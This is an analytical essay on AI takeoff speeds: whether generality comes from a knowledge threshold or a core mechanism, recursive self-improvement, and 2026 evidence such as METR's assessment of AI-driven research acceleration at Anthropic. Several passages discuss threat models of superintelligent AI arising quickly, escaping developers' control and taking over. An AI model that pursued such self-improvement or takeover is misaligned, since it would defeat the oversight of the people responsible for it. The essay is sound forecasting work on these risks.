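GPT-4 had most of an educated adult's general knowledge in 2023, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for reasoning about new problems. People who believe generality comes from a single core mechanism would suggest that it lacked a way of thinking rather than facts. Many of them connect generality with universality, the ability to learn or model anything that can be learned or modelled, given enough time and memory.

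### Humans and chimpanzees

The main evidence is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours only a few million years ago. In his 2021 comments, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that building the first nuclear plant took physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other subjects that none of our distant ancestors needed, so natural selection can't have prepared us for each one separately. It works by adding genes, "and not too many of them", so he thinks a fairly small change to something like a chimpanzee brain must have made us capable in all these domains at once. As an illustration, he suggested that chimpanzees already have perception, concepts and several kinds of memory, and that adding reflection to these might produce a human mind.

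A small biological change isn't necessarily a single mechanism, though. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Most of those differences probably do nothing, but thousands could still matter. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes a more cautious version of the idea from Arbital, a website Yudkowsky wrote for. In that version, people gained some set of new cognitive algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, which together helped with problems that many domains share. It doesn't specify how many changes there were.

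In a reply quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities could therefore go unused for a very long time. Evolution doesn't select for traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from teaching others even when the group gains enormously. AI developers will try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow much more steadily than it did in evolution.

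One commenter compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and masters it unusually fast. A graph of the physicist's ability in algebra would show a jump, but only because they had spent the earlier years learning something else.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano showed only that AI might develop differently, then assumed smooth progress by default. However evolution got there, the existence of people proves that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in ability, which is a good reason to take a jump seriously. But a jump on one route to general intelligence doesn't rule out a more gradual route, and developers who want useful systems have reason to look for one.

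*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that evolution still provides some evidence for jumps in ability, though weak. Evolution and gradient descent both take small steps that bring immediate improvement. If ability rose very quickly through small steps, there must be regions in the range of possible minds where small changes greatly increase ability, and a search aimed directly at intelligence should be more likely to find them than one that comes across them by chance. A reader replied that evolution may have started selecting for general intelligence only recently, and then made steady progress that was fast only by evolution's standards. A few million years is more than 100,000 generations, which is enough for many small steps.

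### Brains or culture?

AI Impacts questions whether the comparison is about individual minds, because people may owe their success largely to the intelligence of groups, which language and other innovations make possible. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Aboriginal people but didn't know how to prepare it safely. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to show how badly people can do without the knowledge that others have built up.

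Tests of young children support the same conclusion. Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees in "Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition" (2007). The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children scored about twice as high on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone. Because the children were only two, this doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well, but it suggests that learning from others is an early part of the difference.

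The timing also fits an explanation based on culture. Our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so people with roughly modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for about 96% of our history. Whatever biological change made civilisation possible was far from enough to produce it by itself.

Culture can have a threshold of its own, however. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the author of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites experiments on how accurately learners copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and then teaches one other person, the expected number of people who ever hold it, including its inventor, is

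1 / (1 − p)

If learners copy a skill with 90% accuracy, one in 10 fails to learn it. At 95%, one in 20 fails, and at 99%, one in 100. Suppose one learner in 15 also improves the skill. At 90% accuracy, the group loses skills more often than it improves them. At 95%, improvements are more common than losses, so knowledge can build up. A small gain in memory or attention could therefore have large effects without adding a new faculty. But some skills are easier to copy than others. A group that can reliably teach fishing may still be unable to teach house-building, so the number of skills it can keep may grow gradually.

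If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, comparing the two is less useful for predicting a future jump in AI. Language models start with a large part of the written record, and developers can copy a finished model without errors. From the beginning, these models have had much of what separated people from chimpanzees.

Brain size is another possible explanation, since human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains. AI Impacts points out that if size is the explanation, adding computer hardware should bring unusually large gains. But developers would have noticed those gains and would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they approached human-level AI. A jump would then require a sudden change in how much hardware helps, and AI Impacts knows of no particular reason to expect one.

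### Could developers make evolution's mistake?

Christiano expects universality to appear early if it is useful. Designers can accept a slower or more expensive system in return for generality, so the first universal AI should be weak in other ways. In the essay that he and Yudkowsky discuss, Christiano also said that researchers could probably already build AIs that would learn anything given enough time, but didn't bother because such systems would be extremely slow.

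Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that the first universal systems would be weaker than people. He doubted that they would stay weak for years, since a developer with an exciting result could give its system a hundred times as much computing power. The system might also have skills that our ancestors lacked when they became general, such as writing code. On this point the two disagree mostly about how long the weak stage lasts.

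Ngo questioned whether developers would do better than evolution. Christiano's reply holds only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Ngo gave these conditions probabilities of 50% and 30%, which puts the chance of both at 15% if they are independent. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments were speculative and covered few of the relevant considerations.

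One reason for the low 30% is that whole fields can miss good ideas. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

A late discovery could cause a bigger jump in AI than in other technologies, because computing power keeps growing before researchers find the idea. Suppose the performance of an old method grows with the tenth root of computing power, and that of a new method with the fifth root. If researchers find the new method when they have a million units of computing power, it is four times as good as the old one. If they find it when they have a trillion, it is sixteen times as good. Growth in computing power would make the jump smaller if it could substitute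 for ideas. Ngo was unsure which case applies, but thought it more plausible that computing power and ideas now strengthen each other.

Another of Ngo's reasons is that developers don't select directly for usefulness either. They train a network on something easy to measure and hope that the abilities they want will follow. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text rather than to do a particular job. If general AI comes about this way, developers could stumble on generality much as evolution did.

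The record since 2020 favours Christiano so far. Models trained to predict text became useful gradually. The reasoning models of 2024 may be a powerful idea that developers were slow to exploit, but they sped up progress over several years rather than causing a single large leap. Ngo himself noted that people can make up for an AI's missing skills, while an animal has to manage on its own.

### General intelligence as a binary property

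Thane Ruthenis takes a stricter view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), arguing that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, "with nothing in-between". On this view, a system with general intelligence works differently from one without it and will eventually be far more capable.

The main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A set of rules is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. A system that falls just short can't, however large it is. Ruthenis also mentions probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the rules that any good reasoner must follow. Ruthenis uses both analogies to argue that some important abilities are all-or-nothing, and that there may be only one way to have them.

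Ruthenis then argues that human intelligence is an ability of this kind. People can imagine and model any mathematical object, at least with pen and paper. They also group the parts of a complicated system into simpler wholes, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Each level of description has its own rules, so knowing grammar doesn't tell anyone how stories work. Because an agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, it has to rely on such simplifications. It can't know in advance what the next level will be like, so it needs to be able to model anything.

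A commenter asked what the world would look like if no such property existed. Ruthenis expected that some animals would then think in ways people couldn't follow, so that octopuses, for instance, might often do things that benefited them for reasons we could never work out. In fact, people seem able to understand any animal's behaviour. But this shows only that we can model simpler minds. Another reader objected that we may be smarter than octopuses without having reached any ceiling.

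The analogy with computers also suggests that the threshold for generality could be low, because very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved to be Turing-complete, is a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so a list of eight cases defines the whole system. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggested that minds may be similar, and that AI may have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the mid-1990s, in which case there might be no further threshold to cross.

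Universality also doesn't guarantee usefulness. If it means something like Turing-completeness, it only describes what a system can compute in principle. A pocket calculator isn't Turing-complete, but it is far more useful for arithmetic than Rule 110, which is. A person with enough paper could follow the steps of any program without understanding its purpose. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that an idealised transformer with unlimited numerical precision is Turing-complete, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what a real language model can do in a reasonable time.

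### A general mind that starts weak

Ruthenis allows that a general mind may not be impressive at first. The core mechanism might have little computing power, or the rest of the system might seldom use it. Instincts might override it, as they often do in people, or the system might not have learned to use it well. The change in how the mind works would then come somewhat before the change in what it can do, as it did for people, who were hunter-gatherers for a very long time.

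Ruthenis nevertheless expects the first such AI to be powerful from the start. Language models already have vast computing resources and skills, so a core mechanism that formed inside one could draw on both. If the mechanism did start weak, developers might not notice, because most of the system's behaviour would still come from its older, specialised parts.

One commenter asked why the jump shouldn't end at or below human level, since Ruthenis thinks nearly everyone has the core mechanism and most people can't take over the world. Ruthenis replied that people are limited by their brains' resources and by their lack of control over their own instincts, and that AI training wouldn't naturally stop at the same limits. Developers would keep training a weak general system that they had mistaken for a narrow one. This explains how a system could pass human level, but the danger then comes from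 continued training as well as from the mechanism. A developer who increased a system's resources slowly might still see it pass through several weaker stages.

The same commenter accepted that universality is binary but saw no reason for a jump. The variety and generality of a system's methods could grow continuously until it counted as universal. Ruthenis answered that a system past this point can invent new concepts and build on them by itself, without needing outside corrections at every step. That is a claim about learning speed, and it could be true of a system whose abilities were still modest when it became universal.

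Ruthenis's view is difficult to test because a general mind may start out weak, which could make it hard to distinguish from a narrow system with enough ready-made skills. A system's behaviour would clearly settle the matter only if it produced gibberish or took over the world, and Ruthenis placed language models in the grey area between the two.

### A simple algorithm in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects the core mechanism to resemble the human cortex. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends a scenario common in AI discussions a decade or two earlier, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

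Byrnes thinks the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts in a random state. The same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. It must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building it have to fit in the genome. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, the whole human genome contains about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. Byrnes therefore expects a new kind of AI, quite different from language models, to need between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence.

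A mechanism that is short to describe can still take a long time to find. One critic noted that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, though developing it took many years of research. Another replied that our ancestors' brains had to work at every stage, so the cortex might combine something like 20 innovations, and an AI with only some of them would be a weaker but working mind. Others replied that engineers copying a finished brain could add its parts in a different order from evolution, and may have nothing that works until the last part is in place, like someone copying a dismantled steam engine.

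Byrnes expects little warning for a different reason. A new kind of AI will attract attention only when it does things that language models can't, and Byrnes thinks it will be almost finished by then. This is plausible, and as language models improve, a new AI will have to do more to stand out. But that improvement also means that older systems would already be doing a large share of intellectual work when the new AI arrived. It could overtake them quickly without being the first useful general AI.

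Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares also start from human generality in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and people as unusual for the range of things they can predict and steer. They mainly argue that developers don't know how to control a superintelligent machine's goals, which would be a problem whether generality came in one jump or by degrees. Yudkowsky has elsewhere spoken of AIs that are "more general" than people, which doesn't fit the idea that generality is strictly binary, though Ruthenis thinks this disagreement is largely about words.

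### The proofs of 2026

In 2023 Ruthenis believed that language models only interpolated, filling in gaps between things people had already worked out. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks it to add 3, it can answer correctly, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable. Ruthenis's explanation was that the model has a ready-made procedure for variables and puts the new name into it. Ruthenis thought a huge collection of such procedures, some of them very abstract, could account for everything language models did, but that the models couldn't develop new ones after training. The evidence Ruthenis gave was that their ideas were stale and they had made no scientific breakthroughs.

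AI now contributes to breakthroughs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

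AI models solved other famous problems at around the same time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. In his post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. These results come from three fields and two companies, so a single lucky find can't explain them.

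Ruthenis anticipated this kind of evidence in a 2023 discussion of the essay. Ruthenis imagined training an AI on everything people knew up to some date and testing whether it could make the discoveries of the following years. Success over a short period wouldn't prove generality, Ruthenis argued, because a language model has read about every field. It might just combine an idea from physics with one from biology when no single person knew both well, whereas a human biologist would have to rediscover the physics. Over a long period, such as 1940 to 2020, interpolation would no longer be enough, but most people would fail the test as well.

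This may well explain some discoveries by AI. It is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had spent more than a century looking for help from other fields, including physics. Still, neither the difficulty of the problem nor the length of the original proof, 17 million lines, is enough to rule it out. Better evidence would be new concepts in the proof that mathematicians later use for other problems.

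If the proofs are interpolation, Ruthenis is also wrong that AI without general intelligence would contribute no novel results, even as a research assistant. A method that can settle the Riemann hypothesis is useful to research even if it is interpolation. If Claude instead has the core mechanism, a general mind has arrived without the dramatic jump that Ruthenis expected. The caveat about weak starts could cover this case, with the real jump still to come. The remaining possibility is that generality comes in degrees, and current models have a lot of it.

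The proofs don't show that models can do everything a scientist does. People had already stated these conjectures precisely, and a computer could check the proofs. Ruthenis thought inventing a new field of science on request would definitively prove generality, but also that only a strongly superintelligent AI could do it. Choosing good questions is a more modest test, and Epoch AI's experiments in November suggest the best public models are still weak at it.

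Some of these questions depend on how much of the work was human. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If Alpöge supplied the decisive new idea, the proof is weaker evidence that Claude can form such ideas by itself, so a record of who suggested what would be valuable. But Ruthenis also expected little from people working with AI that falls short of general intelligence. A large human share would count more strongly against that prediction, because it would mean that a person and such an AI had together solved a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years.

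In 2025 Byrnes argued that the power of language models came almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing knowledge formed a natural ceiling, and it was unclear how to get them far beyond it. One reader asked whether training on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs in Lean, would get them past it. Another reported that OpenAI's o3 produced a flawed proof more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything difficult. A year and a half later, models have clearly passed the ceiling in mathematics. They may still be below it in work that can't be checked automatically, such as founding and running a company, which is one of Byrnes's examples of what general intelligence can do.

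Progress in language models hasn't led Byrnes to give up the idea of a different kind of AI. The *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, which the interviewer arranged after being surprised by the abilities of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, still presents brain-like AI as "a qualitatively different next-generation AI". This position is consistent with the proofs. It implies that language models can do a lot without the core mechanism, and the more they can do, the less the usefulness of AI depends on finding it.

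### How to tell the two thresholds apart

The interconnected-knowledge argument and the core-mechanism claim both predict a sudden change, but they disagree about what would cause it.

| Test | If the threshold is in knowledge | If the threshold is a core mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Give a narrow system many more facts | It becomes general | It stays narrow |
| Remove a random half of a general system's facts | It becomes nearly useless | It makes more mistakes but can learn its way back |
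| Put a general system in a domain where it has few facts | It is lost at first | It soon copes |
| Follow many abilities during training | They jump together once knowledge share is high | They jump together when the mechanism forms, even if knowledge share is low |

Hardly any of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale came from general knowledge, which counts against a threshold in knowledge. But the gains were uneven. GPT-5 scored six points higher in mathematics and no higher in storing long-term memories. A single mechanism that enabled progress in every domain should have raised most abilities together, unless separate faults in the system's design also held some of them back.

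ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing how a system performs in a domain where it has few facts. Scores on it leapt during 2026. If this had happened because a core mechanism had just formed, other abilities should have jumped too, but Epoch AI's index rose at about its usual pace.

The experiments on small models found mechanisms that appeared suddenly, as a mechanism threshold should, such as the attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues transplanted into a new model. But each mechanism served a narrow purpose, and they formed at different times. Generality could be the sum of a great many such mechanisms, and evolution might have built human intelligence the same way. *Secret sauce for intelligence* notes that if there is one decisive ingredient, gradient descent might find it without any researcher knowing what it is.

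Developers could test the two claims more directly by training a model on only as many facts as a ten-year-old knows, with the best available training in reasoning, and then giving it textbooks on a new subject. If it soon performed as well on that subject as a model trained on the whole internet, a knowledge threshold would be very hard to defend. If it performed poorly until it had trained on a large share of everything else, the core-mechanism claim would be doubtful. If it did moderately well and improved a little with each addition of background reading, that would be evidence against both claims.

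## Would a threshold in understanding make progress fast?

How many years AI would take to cross a threshold in understanding depends on how wide the threshold is and how quickly knowledge grows.

### How long the crossing takes

If a conjunctive task needs k pieces of knowledge, a system that knows a share f of the facts succeeds with probability f^k. The crossing, defined here as the period in which success rises from 10% to 90%, begins at f = 0.1^(1/k) and ends at f = 0.9^(1/k). The system's share of the facts must rise from 79.4% to 99.0% if the task needs ten pieces, and from 97.7% to 99.9%, a range a ninth as wide, if it needs a hundred.

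| Pieces needed (k) | Crossing time if knowledge share rises five points a year | Crossing time if the unknown share halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 3.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1,000 | 16 days | 4.4 years |

If knowledge grows by a fixed number of points, interconnection makes the change far more abrupt. If the unknown share halves each year, interconnection barely changes how long the crossing takes, because that share has to shrink by a similar factor each time. The factor is 19.6 for a task that needs ten pieces and never exceeds 21.9, however many pieces the task needs. Needing more pieces does delay the start of the crossing. A system that knows half the facts today would begin it in 1.3 years for a task that needs ten pieces, 4.5 years for a hundred, and 7.8 years for a thousand.

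Halving describes AI better than a steady five points a year, though the yearly factor may not be one half. Steady gains would require rare facts to be as easy to learn as common ones, but language models learn the common ones first. In the quantization model, the combined frequency of the skills a language model still lacks falls as a power of the amount of training text. So if the amount of text grows by a fixed percentage each year, that combined frequency also falls by a fixed percentage each year.

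The missing share may take longer than a year to halve, though. With the model's α at 0.5, each halving takes eight times as much text, so a ten-piece crossing takes about 7,600 times as much. The supply of text would take eight years to grow that much if it tripled annually, and the supply of new human writing grows much more slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at eight out of ten for general knowledge and GPT-5 at nine, which implies that the missing share halved in about two and a half years. At that pace, a ten-piece crossing would take a decade. But there are only two scores, both rounded, and a linear decline in the missing share would fit them just as well.

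None of this applies to the network models in which a large cluster appears all at once. The threshold in those models is a single point, so a system would cross it instantly even if its knowledge were growing very slowly.

### A library waiting to be read

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of AI progress as the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Recalcitrance could be very low for a while if there is a content overhang, a store of human knowledge that the system hasn't been able to use. An AI that reached human level without having absorbed this material could become much more capable just by reading, even if its design were hard to improve.

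A program could read very quickly. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 760 years to read a million books of 100,000 words each. A thousand copies of a program, each reading a thousand words a second, would need 28 hours. If the program could also combine what its copies learned, its knowledge share would rise from low to high within days, and a threshold anywhere in between would hardly matter. Lenat hoped that something similar, but slower, would happen once Cyc could read.

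Bostrom's scenario requires a system to learn to read before it has read much. Language models instead learned to read by training on a large part of the written record. By the time GPT-4 could discuss a textbook sensibly, it had already trained on a great many of them, so most of the overhang that Bostrom described was no longer available to produce a sudden gain.

AI models may still have more to learn from the text they were trained on. They often learn a fact in a form they can use to complete a sentence but not to answer a question, so a better learner could get more out of the same text. Much knowledge also isn't in public text, such as companies' internal records, failed experiments and what a skilled mechanic knows but has never written down. An AI can learn this knowledge only as fast as people record it or the owners of existing records share them.

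Experience may be the largest remaining overhang. Models are still bad at storing long-term memories, so a model that spends a month on a company's accounts gains little lasting skill. If developers fixed this, millions of copies could learn from their work and share what they learned. That could produce a big jump in their knowledge of particular jobs, which is where current models are weakest. But the jump would start from systems that are already useful, and the copies could learn only as fast as they did the work.

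### Chain reactions

AI could also speed up the crossing of the threshold by doing AI research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He argued that it would be odd to expect such minds to need the usual year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips.

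Christiano accepted that powerful AI would speed up AI research but didn't think this implied a jump. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to nuclear fission. In a pile of uranium, the multiplication factor m is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If a pile starts with a thousand neutrons, then after 10,000 generations it has practically none left if m is 0.999, but about 22 million if m is 1.001.

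*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that nothing special happens to the neutrons at that point. A little more uranium moves the factor smoothly from just below one to just above. So a small, smooth change in the underlying quantity can completely change the outcome.

The example shows whether growth continues, which is a separate question from how fast it is. With m at 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. Doubling takes 0.7 seconds if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second. The same 693 generations would take 58 years if each lasted a month, as a round of AI research might.

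Physicists can also tell when a pile is getting close to critical. If m is below one, the pile multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1 / (1 − m), which is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they added layers to the first reactor, and predicted which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. In AI research, people are the outside source. If each improvement leads, with AI's help, to m more, then research already goes ten times as fast as people could manage alone when m is 0.9.

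Another reason to question the comparison, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that intelligence has no equivalent of lost neutrons. An AI that can keep improving itself will eventually make progress, and how fast it does so depends on whether each improvement takes more or less time than the one before. Improvements might take longer because the easy ideas have gone, or less time because the AI doing the research has become smarter.

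Economists' models put these two effects in one equation. In a version that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes to Davidson and colleagues, A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is C × A, and

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With C fixed, progress is proportional to A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and slower than exponential when r is less than 1. When r is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a finite date.

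This looks like Yudkowsky's threshold, but growth just below r = 1 and growth just above it stay similar for a long time. If efficiency initially doubles every year, then after ten years it has risen about 810-fold with r at 0.99 and 1,320-fold with r at 1.01. With r at 1.01, efficiency takes 144 years to become infinite. For the difference to be dramatic within a few years, r must be well above 1.

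*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also objects that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. In practice, an AI has to finish its successor before the successor can help, and training takes time. If the time needed to produce each successor can't fall below some minimum, A never becomes infinite at a finite date, though growth can still be faster than exponential. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, growth would become exponential once doublings reached that length, though it would still be very fast.

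If generations are long, with few releases that are each a large improvement, one release could cut the unknown share twentyfold and cross the whole threshold at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that intermediate models do.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about this feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

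According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers saw "signs of life".

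The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

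On these numbers, Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and 1.9 times with it. If we treat people as the outside source, as in the simple picture, m is about 0.4. This crude calculation suggests that the feedback already matters a good deal but is well short of sustaining itself. Christiano's mediocre self-improver has therefore arrived before any great one. Yudkowsky denied only that the mediocre stage would last long enough to matter, not that it would happen. He suggested it might take a month, or an hour.

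It has lasted longer than a month, but it might not last many years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so to double the overall pace, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate an increase of about twelvefold.

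This can support either side. A tenfold gain in labour only doubled progress, so experiments are already a serious bottleneck. But the gain in labour is very large and recent, and Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

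The warning wasn't as clear as a neutron count, either. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Someone following only publicly released models could have missed about a year of unusually fast progress.

Acceleration also changes the earlier result about interconnection, because more interconnected tasks now cross faster. Suppose the unknown share starts at one half and initially halves at a rate of once a year, but that rate doubles every year. The crossing then takes 16 months for a ten-piece task, 10 months for a hundred pieces and 7 months for a thousand. More interconnection still delays the crossing, and by then research is moving faster. So a high threshold in understanding would make the change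 more sudden if something else were already speeding progress up.

### Paying to get there early

AI Impacts argues that gun makers will spend heavily to reach a valuable speed, and the same argument applies to AI. Suppose a system above the threshold is worth a hundred times as much as one below it, and the cost of reaching any given level halves every year. An investor willing to spend a hundred times the usual amount can get the system 6.6 years early. At first the system costs almost as much as it is worth. As the cost falls over the next few years, its users gain more and more, even though its abilities changed all at once.

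For this to work, investors must know roughly where the threshold is and be able to buy the missing ingredient. Both are more plausible if that ingredient is knowledge than if it is a core mechanism nobody has thought of, because developers can buy text, expert help and computing power. Even for knowledge, an investor in 2019 could hardly have said how much would be enough. Spending can also make the crossing happen sooner without making it slower, since a company that raises its budget tenfold in one year may go through the whole range in that year.

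AI Impacts also considers whether competition could create a threshold. A machine slightly worse than a person might earn little, and one slightly better might take the person's job, even if that level of intelligence is not special in any other way. The group answers that people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so machines overtake people at many different times. This argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but less so for a single demanding job, where an employer has to choose between the person and the machine.

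Revenue from partial systems can also fund better ones, which couldn't happen if partial systems were useless. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd notes that more revenue means more money for computing power. That funding makes the crossing start earlier and gives people more practice with weaker systems, but it also speeds up the later part.

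### Davidson's measure of the width

Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) measures the width of the threshold in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them.

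Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much effective compute. If usefulness had a sharp threshold in resources, the ratio would be small, perhaps two or three. A ratio of 10,000 implies that usefulness grows gradually with resources. Davidson expected the increase to take three years, which means multiplying effective compute by more than twenty each year, compared with about ten each year over the previous decade. He expected the increase to come mainly from faster progress in algorithms, as AI took over more of the research.

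The estimate was very uncertain because nobody had trained either system. In an aggressive case, the gap is tenfold and effective compute grows a hundredfold each year, so crossing the gap takes six months. In a conservative case, the gap is a hundred-millionfold and effective compute grows about threefold a year, so crossing takes 16 years. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the size of the gap, which Davidson had to guess from comparisons such as the differences between human brains and between successive language models.

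Later evidence is more about how quickly AI would cross the gap than about how wide the gap is. METR's assessment supports the mechanism in Davidson's model, since AI is speeding up research and growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster progress. If a doubled pace on Anthropic's index means that effective compute now grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, crossing the same 10,000-fold gap would take two years instead of four. That assumes the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that one company's progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of cognitive work.

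Davidson's later estimates cover what happens after AI can do all AI research, not how quickly it reaches that point. In "How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?" (2025), he and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time.

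Some newer forecasts cover the approach, but only for AI research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of the year. AI research is an unusually favourable case because much of it is programming and a computer can score many of the results. Davidson's measure also includes work such as negotiating a contract or running a school, for which developers have far less to train on.

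The starting date is also unclear. An AI passes Davidson's 20% mark when it could readily do that share of the work, even if nobody has put it to use, so we can't date the crossing from revenue. It may have barely begun if we count only whole tasks done to an employee's standard, as Epoch AI's November tests did, but it may have been under way since 2024 or 2025 if we count parts of tasks.
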